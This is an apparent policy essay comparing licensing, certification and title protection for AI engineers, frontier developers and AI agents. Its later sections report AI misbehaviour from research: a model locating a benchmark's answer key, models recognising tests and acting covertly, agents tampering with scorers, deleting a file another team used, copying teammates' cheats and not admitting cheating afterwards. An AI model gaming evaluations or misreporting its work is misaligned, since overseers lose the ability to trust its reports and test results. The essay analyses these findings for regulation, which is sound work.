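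Under bills in Ohio and Minnesota, the state would license verification organizations. These would be far fewer than AI products, so a small agency could examine each organization closely. The agency would still need people who can tell a good test of an AI agent from a poor one.

### Why a certificate should name the task

No certifier can establish that an agent is safe in general. Chan and colleagues argue that a certificate should contain only claims that somebody can check in practice. They doubt that anyone can give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever break a safety rule. A certifier can check narrower claims, such as which tools the agent can use, how much it may do without approval and whether it deletes sensitive data after use.

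A useful certificate for an agent that handles refunds for a clothing shop might state that the agent runs on a named version of a model, can refund up to $200 on orders from the last 30 days, cannot see full card numbers and passes all other requests to an employee. A tester can try to make the agent break each of these limits. If the shop later raises the refund limit to $2,000 or connects the agent to its payroll, anyone who reads the certificate can see that it no longer applies.

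Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the developer decides what counts as one and which tools and data the audit covers. He advises buyers to check that the audit covers the agent, tools and data they will use. AIUC has also been experimenting with certifying a single customer's installation, which would involve testing the agent with that customer's policies.

Chan and colleagues point out that copies of the same agent can behave differently because they have different users, tools and memories. Someone dealing with an agent therefore needs to know that the certificate belongs to that particular copy and that nobody has revoked it. Web browsers already make a similar check when they confirm that a website controls its address. In some cases it is simpler to check the work, as when a buyer runs tests on code an agent has written, which requires no knowledge of the agent.

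Limits matter even more when an agent acts inside someone's account. In *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), a user lets an agent shop or book on a platform where she already has an account. She should be able to withdraw the permission at any time, and the agent may do only what she could do herself. Zhang and Xu compare three rules for deciding whether the platform must let the agent in:

- If the platform decides, it can block an agent after the user and the developer have invested in making it work there. Both will expect this and invest less.
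- If the user decides, the developer has too little reason to prevent harm to other people, such as leaks of their data or an overloaded website.
- If access depends on a certificate, the platform cannot turn away a certified agent merely because it is automated, but may refuse one that fails the standard.

To qualify, an agent would have to show, for example, that it has the user's explicit permission, keeps records that others can audit, collects no more data than it needs and respects limits on how often it contacts the site. In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification does better than either of the other rules, but they chose the numbers to illustrate their model, so the result is not evidence about real platforms. In the model, platform control does best where protecting other people's privacy matters most, as on a social network.

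If the main shopping and payment platforms refused every agent without a certificate, certification would be voluntary in law but would work much like a practice restriction. A platform that sells its own shopping agent should then have no control over the standard, because it would have an interest in excluding competitors, as North Carolina's dentists had when they decided who could whiten teeth.

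## Licensing the engineers and companies that build AI

A licensing board or certifier that tests a finished AI product has no control over how its developer trained it. Two proposals would apply earlier in development. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argued that engineers should need a license to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, argued that the government should be able to stop a company from training or releasing a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

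### Sharma's license for AI engineers

Sharma proposes regulating AI engineers the way doctors are regulated. Congress or a state would make it illegal to build AI without a license, and a body of AI engineers would decide which degrees, exams and experience an applicant needs. The engineers would also write binding codes of conduct and practice guidelines. Boards would investigate complaints and could fine engineers or suspend or revoke their licenses. Someone harmed by careless engineering could sue the engineer for malpractice.

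The plan depends on a practice restriction, which allows only licensed engineers to do the work. Suppose a manager wants to skip a safety test to meet a launch date. A licensed engineer can refuse, and the manager can't simply hand the job to a colleague, because the colleague could lose a license too. If engineers held only a voluntary certificate, the manager could give the work to someone without one.

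Sharma prefers to license people because she thinks licensing companies or products would strengthen the firms already in the market. A licensed engineer could leave a large company, start a rival and show investors a verified credential. She also expects employers to pay for malpractice insurance, so injured people could collect compensation. If the guidelines required engineers to document their decisions, a plaintiff would have a better chance of finding out what went wrong.

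She would let the licensing body, rather than the legislature, define what counts as building AI, so that the definition can change with the technology. That would give the body more power than North Carolina's dental board had, because the board had to claim that an existing statute covered teeth whitening.

Sharma compares AI with other kinds of engineering, which she describes as licensed. But American states commonly exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, and mainly license those who offer their services to the public. An AI model that a company's employees build for sale looks more like a manufactured product than a bridge. The work has also changed since 2023. AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies by June 2026, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A license would now matter mostly for the people who decide what to build and approve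 the result.

### Three objections

In an interview on a Fordham blog, Sharma listed the main criticisms of her plan and answered each of them.

She disagrees with some critics' view that AI is too young a field to have standards, and points out that a professional standard can accept several schools of thought, as long as each has scientific support. In her article she gave examples of practices that already existed in 2023, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and checking training data for bias.

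Having some standards may not be enough, though, because of how malpractice law would use them. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury can decide that an entire industry has been careless. Sharma would instead judge engineers by the customs of their profession, which protects an engineer who did what others do, so victims would lose their cases where those customs are lax. Her plan would therefore work worst at the start, when the guidelines are crude.

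Others fear that licensing would slow innovation. Sharma replies that innovation means discovery, and that she would accept fewer products if research stayed unrestricted. Drug companies, for example, may study many compounds but sell only those that regulators approve. Her reply is fair for a bad chatbot or a faulty face-recognition system, which does its damage after release, but less convincing for a frontier model, which might help build its successor or escape its developer's control before release.

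The biggest criticism, she says, is that licensing boards tend to be anticompetitive, and lenient when they discipline their own members. She accepts this as a valid concern and proposes barring practicing engineers from the board, or giving half the seats to people from other disciplines.

Barring practicing engineers from the licensing board would address the conflict of interest that troubled the Supreme Court in the dental case. But the board would lose some of the up-to-date expertise that is Sharma's main reason for letting engineers govern themselves. Academics and recently retired engineers could supply some of it. A board with half its seats reserved for outsiders would keep more expertise but might still need state supervision under the Court's ruling.

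Sharma does not expect engineers to welcome licensing. She says doctors also opposed it until patients began suing them in large numbers, and that AI engineers may change their minds for the same reason.

### Canada's software engineers

Protecting the title "engineer" has done little to restrict who writes software in Canada. The provinces reserve the title for people licensed by a professional association, and the associations have long objected to unlicensed programmers who call themselves software engineers. But those programmers could still write the same programs as "developers", and most employers had no reason to care which title they used.

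The provinces restrict the practice of engineering as well, but this has had little effect on ordinary programming. In 2023 Alberta's association lost a case against Jobber, an Edmonton company that makes software for small businesses. The judge found that Jobber's software engineers were not practicing engineering as the act defines it, and that their job titles did not suggest to the public that they held a license. Alberta's legislature then exempted the title "software engineer" from the rule.

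Voluntary credentials have not done much better. The American council that writes engineers' licensing exams introduced a software engineering exam in 2013 and dropped it in 2019 because so few people took it. An AI engineer's license would probably have to be compulsory to reach many of the people who build AI.

### Permission to build a frontier model

Requiring a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model is also a practice restriction, but the restricted work is building AI and the license holder is a company. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system under an independent oversight body. Congress enacted neither proposal.

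California and New York later passed laws that require much less. Frontier developers must publish a safety framework and reports on their models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By June 2026, Amodei thought such disclosure was no longer enough. He wrote that frontier models should be rigorously tested, as cars, airplanes and drugs are, and that the government should block or reverse the release of those that fail, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.

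### Amodei's plan

In November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. He still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, because he thinks that a pause is infeasible, that it would give up great benefits and that authoritarian states must not get there first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes what the law would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it begins to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as at release, and discloses serious incidents.
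2. **Outside testing.** The government or licensed third parties test the models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
3. **Evaluators inside the company.** Outsiders work in the laboratories with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors work in banks.
4. **A waiting period.** A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
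5. **Capability thresholds.** A company may not train or deploy a model above a threshold unless its safety and security have improved to match.

A power to block is weaker than a license requirement, because a company can go ahead unless the regulator acts in time, whereas a company that needs a license has to wait until it gets one. The second principle therefore relies on the first and third, through which the regulator learns what a company is training before it has finished. The thresholds are closer to a license, because a company would have to show that it had met a condition before it could continue.

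Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so they don't bind other companies and bind Anthropic only for a short time.

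A simple calculation shows what the waiting period could do. Suppose the next model would take 120 days to build with the new model's help and 240 days with only the old one's. During the wait, the old model keeps working at half the new one's speed, and then the new one takes over. Now suppose AI has become much better at research, so the job would take 12 days with the new model and 120 with the old.

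| Wait before the new model may help | Days to build the next model, if the new model works twice as fast as the old | Days, if it works ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 12 |
| 14 days | 127 | 25 |
| 60 days | 150 | 66 |
| 90 days | 165 | 93 |

A 60-day wait makes the work take 25 percent longer in the first case and more than five times as long in the second. The rule delays work little while progress is gradual, and delays it a lot only if AI starts to speed up its own development, which is the danger Amodei has in mind. Anthropic's 14 days would barely slow the first case but double the time in the second.

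Enforcing the wait would require more than counting days. Anthropic's version lets a new model work on safety and security from the first day and forbids only research meant to make future models more capable. Many projects serve both purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. An evaluator inside the company would have to decide which kind of work a project was, and would face the same difficulty Illinois has in separating therapy from conversation.

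### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially when they sell a single family of models, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

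The argument that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones is sound but incomplete. If assessments, tests and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on them, and a company with $500 million would spend 4 percent. A company with $10 million in revenue would have to close.

Others besides Sacks are suspicious of rules that come from the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether AI companies should police themselves and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wanted regulation, but not regulation designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on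 the subject, that his support for regulation had drawn accusations of regulatory capture.

The usual reply is that the rules would spare small companies. The clearest version is in a framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, five months before Amodei's plan. A developer would have to meet two tests before the obligations applied:

- It builds models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.
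- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

A startup with $10 million in revenue would normally be exempt, however large its model. A company with $500 million has more reason to worry, because once it passed the revenue threshold it would pay nearly the same fixed costs as a rival a hundred times its size.

In October Sacks attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that a threshold of 10²⁵ calculations would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley. He has a point about the threshold. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁵ would take about 7 million chip-hours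 and cost $14 million, which many startups can raise, and the price will fall as chips improve. But cheap computing alone would not bring a small company under the bill if it kept the second test from Anthropic's framework.

Exempting small companies could leave some dangerous models outside the law. VandeHei and Allen mention that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. Anthropic's framework says that it may later make sense to add a threshold based on what a model can do, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Replacing the test of revenue and spending with such a threshold would bring a small company's dangerous model under the law, but it would also bring back the burden that Sacks objects to. Once a small company can build a dangerous model, any threshold will either leave that model outside the law or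 place the burden on a small company.

Other parts of the plan don't fit the theory of capture well. The waiting period would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could catch up with existing models while it waited. Unlike some proposals for certified AI products, the plan also doesn't protect companies from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a company that complied with the law should still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care.

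Capability thresholds are more open to suspicion. If developers may not exceed a certain capability without proving that their safety measures match, a leading developer with a large safety staff can qualify sooner than a challenger. Much would depend on who wrote the test, and Anthropic should not write it.

In September, Sacks argued that product liability should discipline AI developers, rather than government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability treats large and small companies alike and requires no agency to predict what will go wrong. But a developer whose model helped someone cause a deadly epidemic could not pay for the damage, and a lawsuit would come only after people had died. Even Friedman accepted harm to outsiders as an argument for licensing.

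### The European Union's powers without a license

The European Union regulates the same companies without licensing them. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Anthropic's framework uses the same figure but adds a test of revenue or spending. Under the Act, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It does not need the Commission's approval to release the model.

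Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | A license | Amodei's plan | The EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a company release a model if the regulator does nothing? | No | Yes, if it meets the law's conditions | Yes |
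| Can the regulator stop a release? | Yes, by refusing | Yes | Yes |
| Can it stop training? | Only if the license covers training | Yes | Mostly not, because the act generally exempts research before a model goes on the market |
| Must a company wait before a new model helps build the next? | Only if the license requires it | Yes | No |

The European system resembles registration with strong powers of inspection. A company can release a model without waiting for official approval, so a slow regulator cannot keep a new competitor off the market. But the Commission may learn of a danger only after people are using the model. A recall can take a faulty service offline but cannot retrieve a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

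Europe is also using both regulation and liability. Constantin reports that Europe's strict product liability rules start on December 9, 2026. Amodei wants the same combination for the United States.

### Legal obstacles in the United States

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the fullest account of the challenges an American licensing agency would face under the First Amendment and administrative law. Mark and Scher both work at organizations concerned with dangerous AI and favor requiring approval for frontier models, so their list of difficulties is more credible than their confidence that the law can overcome them.

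The free-speech problem depends on what the government restricts. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule under which he needed a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court agreed that his software was speech. The appeals court declined to extend that view to object code, the version that only machines read. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, so the law remains unsettled.

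Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. They think an approval system with clear procedures would probably survive in court, even if judges found some protected speech in a model. Keeping AI research secret, as the United States does with some nuclear research, would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

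By the same reasoning, Sharma's license may be more vulnerable to legal challenge than a license for companies. A rule letting only license holders write AI software could apply to a graduate student who publishes an algorithm, which is close to the restriction Bernstein challenged. The rule would be safer if it covered only paid work on commercial products. Oregon's engineering law survived in roughly this form after Järlström's lawsuit.

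Administrative law may be the bigger obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance, so the president could not tell an existing agency to start licensing models without it. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed no new law. A state would not face this doctrine, but it would struggle to control training that a company could move elsewhere.

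Even with a new statute, the agency might be too slow. Mark and Scher warn that AI progresses faster than agencies can make rules. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them, which often takes more than a year. A developer might release several new models in that time. Congress could set shorter deadlines, but companies and the public would then have less time to find mistakes in a rule.

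The Constitution also limits how a government may take away something a person or company is entitled to. Mark and Scher advise Congress to state exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If a company gained a right to its model as soon as training began, the agency might have to hold a hearing before stopping a dangerous run. If the right began only with final approval, the agency could act faster, but a company might spend billions of dollars with no assurance that it could use the result.

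Anthropic's framework lists ways to restrain such an agency. The agency might have to ask a court for each order, with temporary orders available in an emergency. It might also be allowed to act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or a finding of significant danger by the developer or an independent evaluator, and not on its own view of a model's risk. Under the second limit, a lenient evaluator could keep a dangerous model on the market even if the agency's own experts disagreed. The framework warns that companies will look for lenient evaluators and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, much as Duflo and her colleagues did with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

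## What changes when the license holder is an AI agent

Regulators license doctors on the assumption that each one can see only so many patients, works in much the same way from one month to the next, and would lose her livelihood if the board revoked her license. None of this is true of an AI agent. A regulator can license a company instead, but still has to examine the agent, keep track of its copies and stop them when they fail.

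Hadfield and Koh (2025) make the general case for licensing agents in *An Economy of AI Agents*. People who hire a worker cannot spell out everything they want, so they rely on shared norms to fill the gaps. An AI agent told to make $1 million may fill them in unexpected ways, because its developers cannot be sure what goal it learned in training. Agents that deal with other agents are even harder to predict. Ordinary contracts control such behavior poorly, so Hadfield and Koh think "a digital analog of occupational licensing may be necessary". Agents that work in law, finance or critical infrastructure would need special training, and some might have to stay on approved platforms where others can monitor them.

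This argument supports checking agents before they start work, but it doesn't by itself favor a compulsory license over a certificate. As with human workers, the case for a license is stronger where bad work harms outsiders, as when a blackout affects everybody on the grid.

### One license for every copy

One doctor's mistakes affect only her own patients, but every copy of an AI system has the same flaws. The comparison below assumes that a doctor and an AI system each make a serious error in one of every 1,000 consultations. The caseloads are also assumed.

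| | One doctor | One widely used AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations a day | 20 | 20,000 |
| Working days a year | 220 | 365 |
| Consultations a year | 4,400 | 7,300,000 |
| Serious errors a year | 4.4 | 7,300 |

The system is no more dangerous per patient than a doctor. It would take about 1,660 doctors to see as many people, and together they would also make 7,300 errors. But the doctors' errors would have many causes. Suppose all the system's errors come from overlooking one dangerous combination of drugs, which one patient in 1,000 takes. Every one of those patients gets the wrong answer, and a second opinion from another copy doesn't help. A second doctor would have a good chance of knowing about the danger.

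Copying also has advantages. If someone notices the flaw after 30 days, it will have harmed 600 patients, but one correction then protects all later patients. Six hundred similar errors are also easier to notice than the four or so that a doctor makes in a year, as long as the reports reach one place. Thorough testing also becomes cheap per consultation. An examination that cost $1 million would add 14 cents to each of the system's consultations in the first year, compared with $227 for each of the doctor's. Licensing and certification can both take advantage of this, but a title law like California's cannot, because it involves no examination.

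But a practice restriction could make shared flaws more dangerous. Hadfield and Koh warn that errors may not average out when many companies use copies of the same agent. They mention the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading. If only two medical systems passed a strict examination, a flaw in either could affect a large share of patients, and a board might not dare to suspend it. Voluntary certification would leave more systems in use, so a single flaw would reach fewer people, but some of those systems would be bad.

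### When an update changes the system

A German Meister never retakes his examination, which is tolerable because a craftsman's skills change slowly. But an AI company can replace its model overnight, and the license would then cover a system that nobody had examined.

Even a product that has not changed may contain more than one model. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before its June 2026 release. The product fell back to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, on roughly 8 percent of tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, and others measured the combination. A licensing examiner should test the combination, because that is what customers get.

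Checking an update properly takes many cases. A retest with 1,000 consultations would turn up about one serious error at the old rate and about two if the update had doubled the rate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 consultations, the figures would be about 10 and 20, which is much clearer. If the company in the example first gave the new version to 5 percent of its users, it would reach 10,000 consultations in ten days. An update that doubled the error rate would harm about 10 extra patients in that time, compared with 200 if everyone had received it.

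A practice restriction can work with updates if it lets companies release them in stages and requires them to halt a release when errors rise. If it requires a full examination for each update, urgent security fixes will have to wait. Certification works more easily with updates, because a certificate that names a version stops applying when the version changes, and the service can continue without it. Title protection works worst, because a product could keep the same title after every update and customers would have no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

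### Who bears the penalty

Revoking a doctor's license stops her from treating patients, and may make other doctors more careful for fear of losing theirs. When the license holder is an AI system, revocation can stop every copy at once, but the threat of it can deter only the company behind the system, because a model has no income or career to lose.

Companies can treat a fine as a cost. If a safety check costs $2 million a year, and skipping it brings a 10 percent chance of a $5 million fine, the expected fine is only $500,000. The fine would have to exceed $20 million before skipping the check cost more than doing it. Losing permission to operate could cost a company far more than that. Under a title law, it would lose only the right to use a title, and losing a certificate would harm it only if customers noticed. The difference in penalties therefore favors practice restriction, provided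 that the company cannot relaunch the same model under a new name.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make someone answer for an agent. One is to require by law that every agent have a registered person or company responsible for all its actions. But they point out that the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, think this is less of an obstacle. They argue that a company only has to foresee the kind of harm, and that companies already have warning from published cases of agents exceeding their instructions. They cite California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which may test what precautions a developer owes the public. The state sued on November 16, 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents, and accuses the company of developing and testing powerful models without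 adequate safeguards.

The alternative is to make the agent itself a legal person, as the law did with corporations. Victims could then sue the agent, but they could collect only if it had assets that a court could seize. An agent with $10,000 that did $1 million of damage would leave most of the damages unpaid, and its developer might welcome that arrangement. Legal personhood would protect victims only if the law also required the agent to hold enough capital or insurance.

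### General models and models beyond a board's reach

A general AI model can give legal, medical and financial advice in the same conversation, whereas a pharmacist doesn't start practicing law at a customer's request. If a state required a license for each kind of work, the developer would have to pass many examinations or train the model to refuse a large number of ordinary questions. If the state licensed only products sold for a purpose, it would leave out general assistants, as the Illinois therapy law probably does. Title protection avoids this problem. Certification does too, because a developer can ask a certifier to examine only the tasks it wants to advertise.

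Enforcement also depends on where an AI system runs. A state board can order a local company to close its service, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded and altered, and an operator abroad may ignore the order. This weakens both restricted practices and protected titles, since an altered copy can be set up to use the title "doctor" as easily as to give medical advice. Certification is affected least because buyers can still choose a tested system, but a certificate for the original model should not cover an altered copy.

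### Exams that a model has already seen

Exams for people work partly because candidates seldom know the questions in advance. A developer may train its model on much of the public internet, including old exams and their answers. This is one reason to discount AI models' nearly perfect scores on medical exams.

Examiners can keep their questions private to keep them out of training data. The AI security company Gray Swan does this for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. But a developer may keep a copy of any questions the examiner sends to a model on the developer's own servers, so a serious examination would need new questions each time.

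A model can sometimes find the answers to a test while taking it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The questions were so oddly specific that the model guessed they came from a test, identified which one, found the answer key and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model got around the test using the same skill the test was meant to measure.

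### Models that recognize a test

A harder problem arises when a model can tell a test from real work. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

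Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so their results do not show how often a model considers the question unprompted. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs that a model recognized it was being tested in about 26 percent of the problems in a well-known coding test, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations.

Whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is less certain. In research by OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo, models acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being tested, and less often when researchers added such reasoning. But Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*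 (2026) cites a study in which models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. A licensing board could likewise be unable to pass or fail an applicant that seemed to recognize its exam.

Adding more exam questions wouldn't solve this. Suppose one model follows the rules in every test and breaks them in every real job, while another follows them half the time in both. The first scores 100 percent on the exam and the second 50 percent, although the first is worse on the job. If the examiner added an equal number of real cases and reported only the average, both would score 50 percent. Vishwarupe and colleagues use nearly this example to prove that an average score cannot reveal the difference, so the examiner has to report behavior in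 tests and in ordinary use separately.

An exam can still show that a model is able to diagnose a rare disease or that it sometimes breaks a rule, but it cannot show that a model that behaved well in the test will keep behaving well with patients. This counts against a license that depends on one exam before release, and favors any arrangement, compulsory or voluntary, that keeps checking samples of real work.

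### Agents that cheat

Gray Swan's tracker, which opened in December 2026, also measures how often agents cheat at ordinary tasks (called reward hacking), for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The table gives six of the results.

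| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's three models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, so a license for the developer as a whole would reveal little about any one of its products. A pass mark would also be difficult to apply near the boundary. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, but the margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so nobody could say whether it met a limit of 5 percent. A certificate can publish the rate with its margin and let buyers decide. A license has to draw a line somewhere, although a loose limit would at least exclude the worst models. (Gray Swan also sells private tests to developers, but it pays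 for the public ones itself.)

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every model it checked on hacking exercises. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five models, over 475 runs each, cheated at rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. These rates are not comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and most of the models were different. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats them as lower bounds, because the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, which suggests that training matters more than ability.

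When AISI later asked the models what they had done, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Medical discipline depends heavily on doctors' notes and testimony, and an AI agent's account of its own work is evidently a poor substitute. Instructing agents not to cheat does not fully solve the problem, because they sometimes cheat even while referring to the instruction in their reasoning, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).

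An examiner can, however, plant shortcuts in an exam to see whether an agent takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in a set of computing tasks, and software detects when an agent takes a shortcut. A licensing board could repeat such a test thousands of times, which it could not do with a human candidate. The test would catch only the shortcuts its designers had planted, and it might fail with a model that recognized the trap.

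An exam taken alone may also be poor evidence of how an agent behaves in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat was labeled "accepted", 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated as well, and most copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A company that uses 50 licensed agents together may therefore need a separate check of the group, which a certificate for one installation could provide more easily than a general license.

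### Identifiers, registers and platforms that refuse

A patient can look up a doctor's name, but nobody can tell from a message which AI agent sent it. Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an agent an identifier linked to a legally responsible person or company, much as a license plate links a car to its owner. The link could stay hidden until someone had a legal reason to ask for it. Blycha and colleagues would add an independent register of agents and advise organizations to deal only with registered ones.

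Suppose an agent asks a pharmacy to renew a prescription:

1. The agent sends its identifier along with the request.
2. The pharmacy's software checks that the identifier belongs to this copy and finds it on the register.
3. It checks that the agent's license covers renewals of this drug and that nobody has revoked it.
4. The pharmacy fills the prescription or refuses, and its software records the request and the result.
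5. If the patient comes to harm, the pharmacy reports it. The board can use the record to find the responsible company and can revoke the license for every copy.

The pharmacy, not the agent, should keep this log, given what AISI found about models' accounts of themselves. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their records where no secure system exists. They also question how long a bad record should last, since a permanent ban for one accidental breach may be too harsh. Long favorable records can also lead customers to choose a few established agents and overlook good new ones.

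Registration mainly makes the other rules enforceable, especially practice restriction. A state that lets pharmacies fill prescriptions only from licensed agents does not have to define medical advice or search private computers. An altered model on a private computer can still recommend a drug, but it can't obtain it. Courts, banks and hospitals could refuse unlicensed agents in the same way.

But the system depends on wide adoption. An identifier is useless to a pharmacy whose software can't read it, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the system as one of its limits. Chan and colleagues also note that people can strip identifying data from an agent's output. These tools do nothing about advice in a private chat, where no pharmacy or court is present to refuse it. For such advice, a state has to rely mostly on title rules and certificates.

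### What a credential is for when judgment is cheap

*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that licenses certify human judgment because it used to be scarce, and that AI now supplies competent-looking judgment at almost no cost. The law still requires a licensed doctor to sign a prescription, even if a model did most of the reasoning. The limited number of doctors therefore keeps the price high while the cost of the work falls sharply. Most of the price pays for the signature if, for example, a doctor charges $50 to approve a renewal that costs an AI system 10 cents to prepare.

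This is a good argument against making patients pay for signatures that add nothing, but a weaker one against credentials in general, because advice that looks competent is not always right. Lovén himself lists verified information among the things that have become scarce. When every chatbot sounds like an expert, buyers have more trouble telling good advice from bad, which is Akerlof's lemons problem again. A credential based on a real test then becomes more valuable, so the argument favors certification over practice restriction.

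Lovén suggests several replacements for the traditional license. A credential could cover a particular way of working with AI instead of the whole practitioner, much as pilots need a separate rating for some types of aircraft. A doctor might then qualify to supervise one renewal system but not another. Alternatively, whoever signs the AI's work could be strictly liable for it and pay for its errors even if she had been careful. The $50 would then buy the patient a right to compensation for those errors. But at the error rate assumed above, a doctor who signed for 20,000 consultations a day would be liable for about 20 serious errors daily, so only a company with substantial insurance could hold such a credential.
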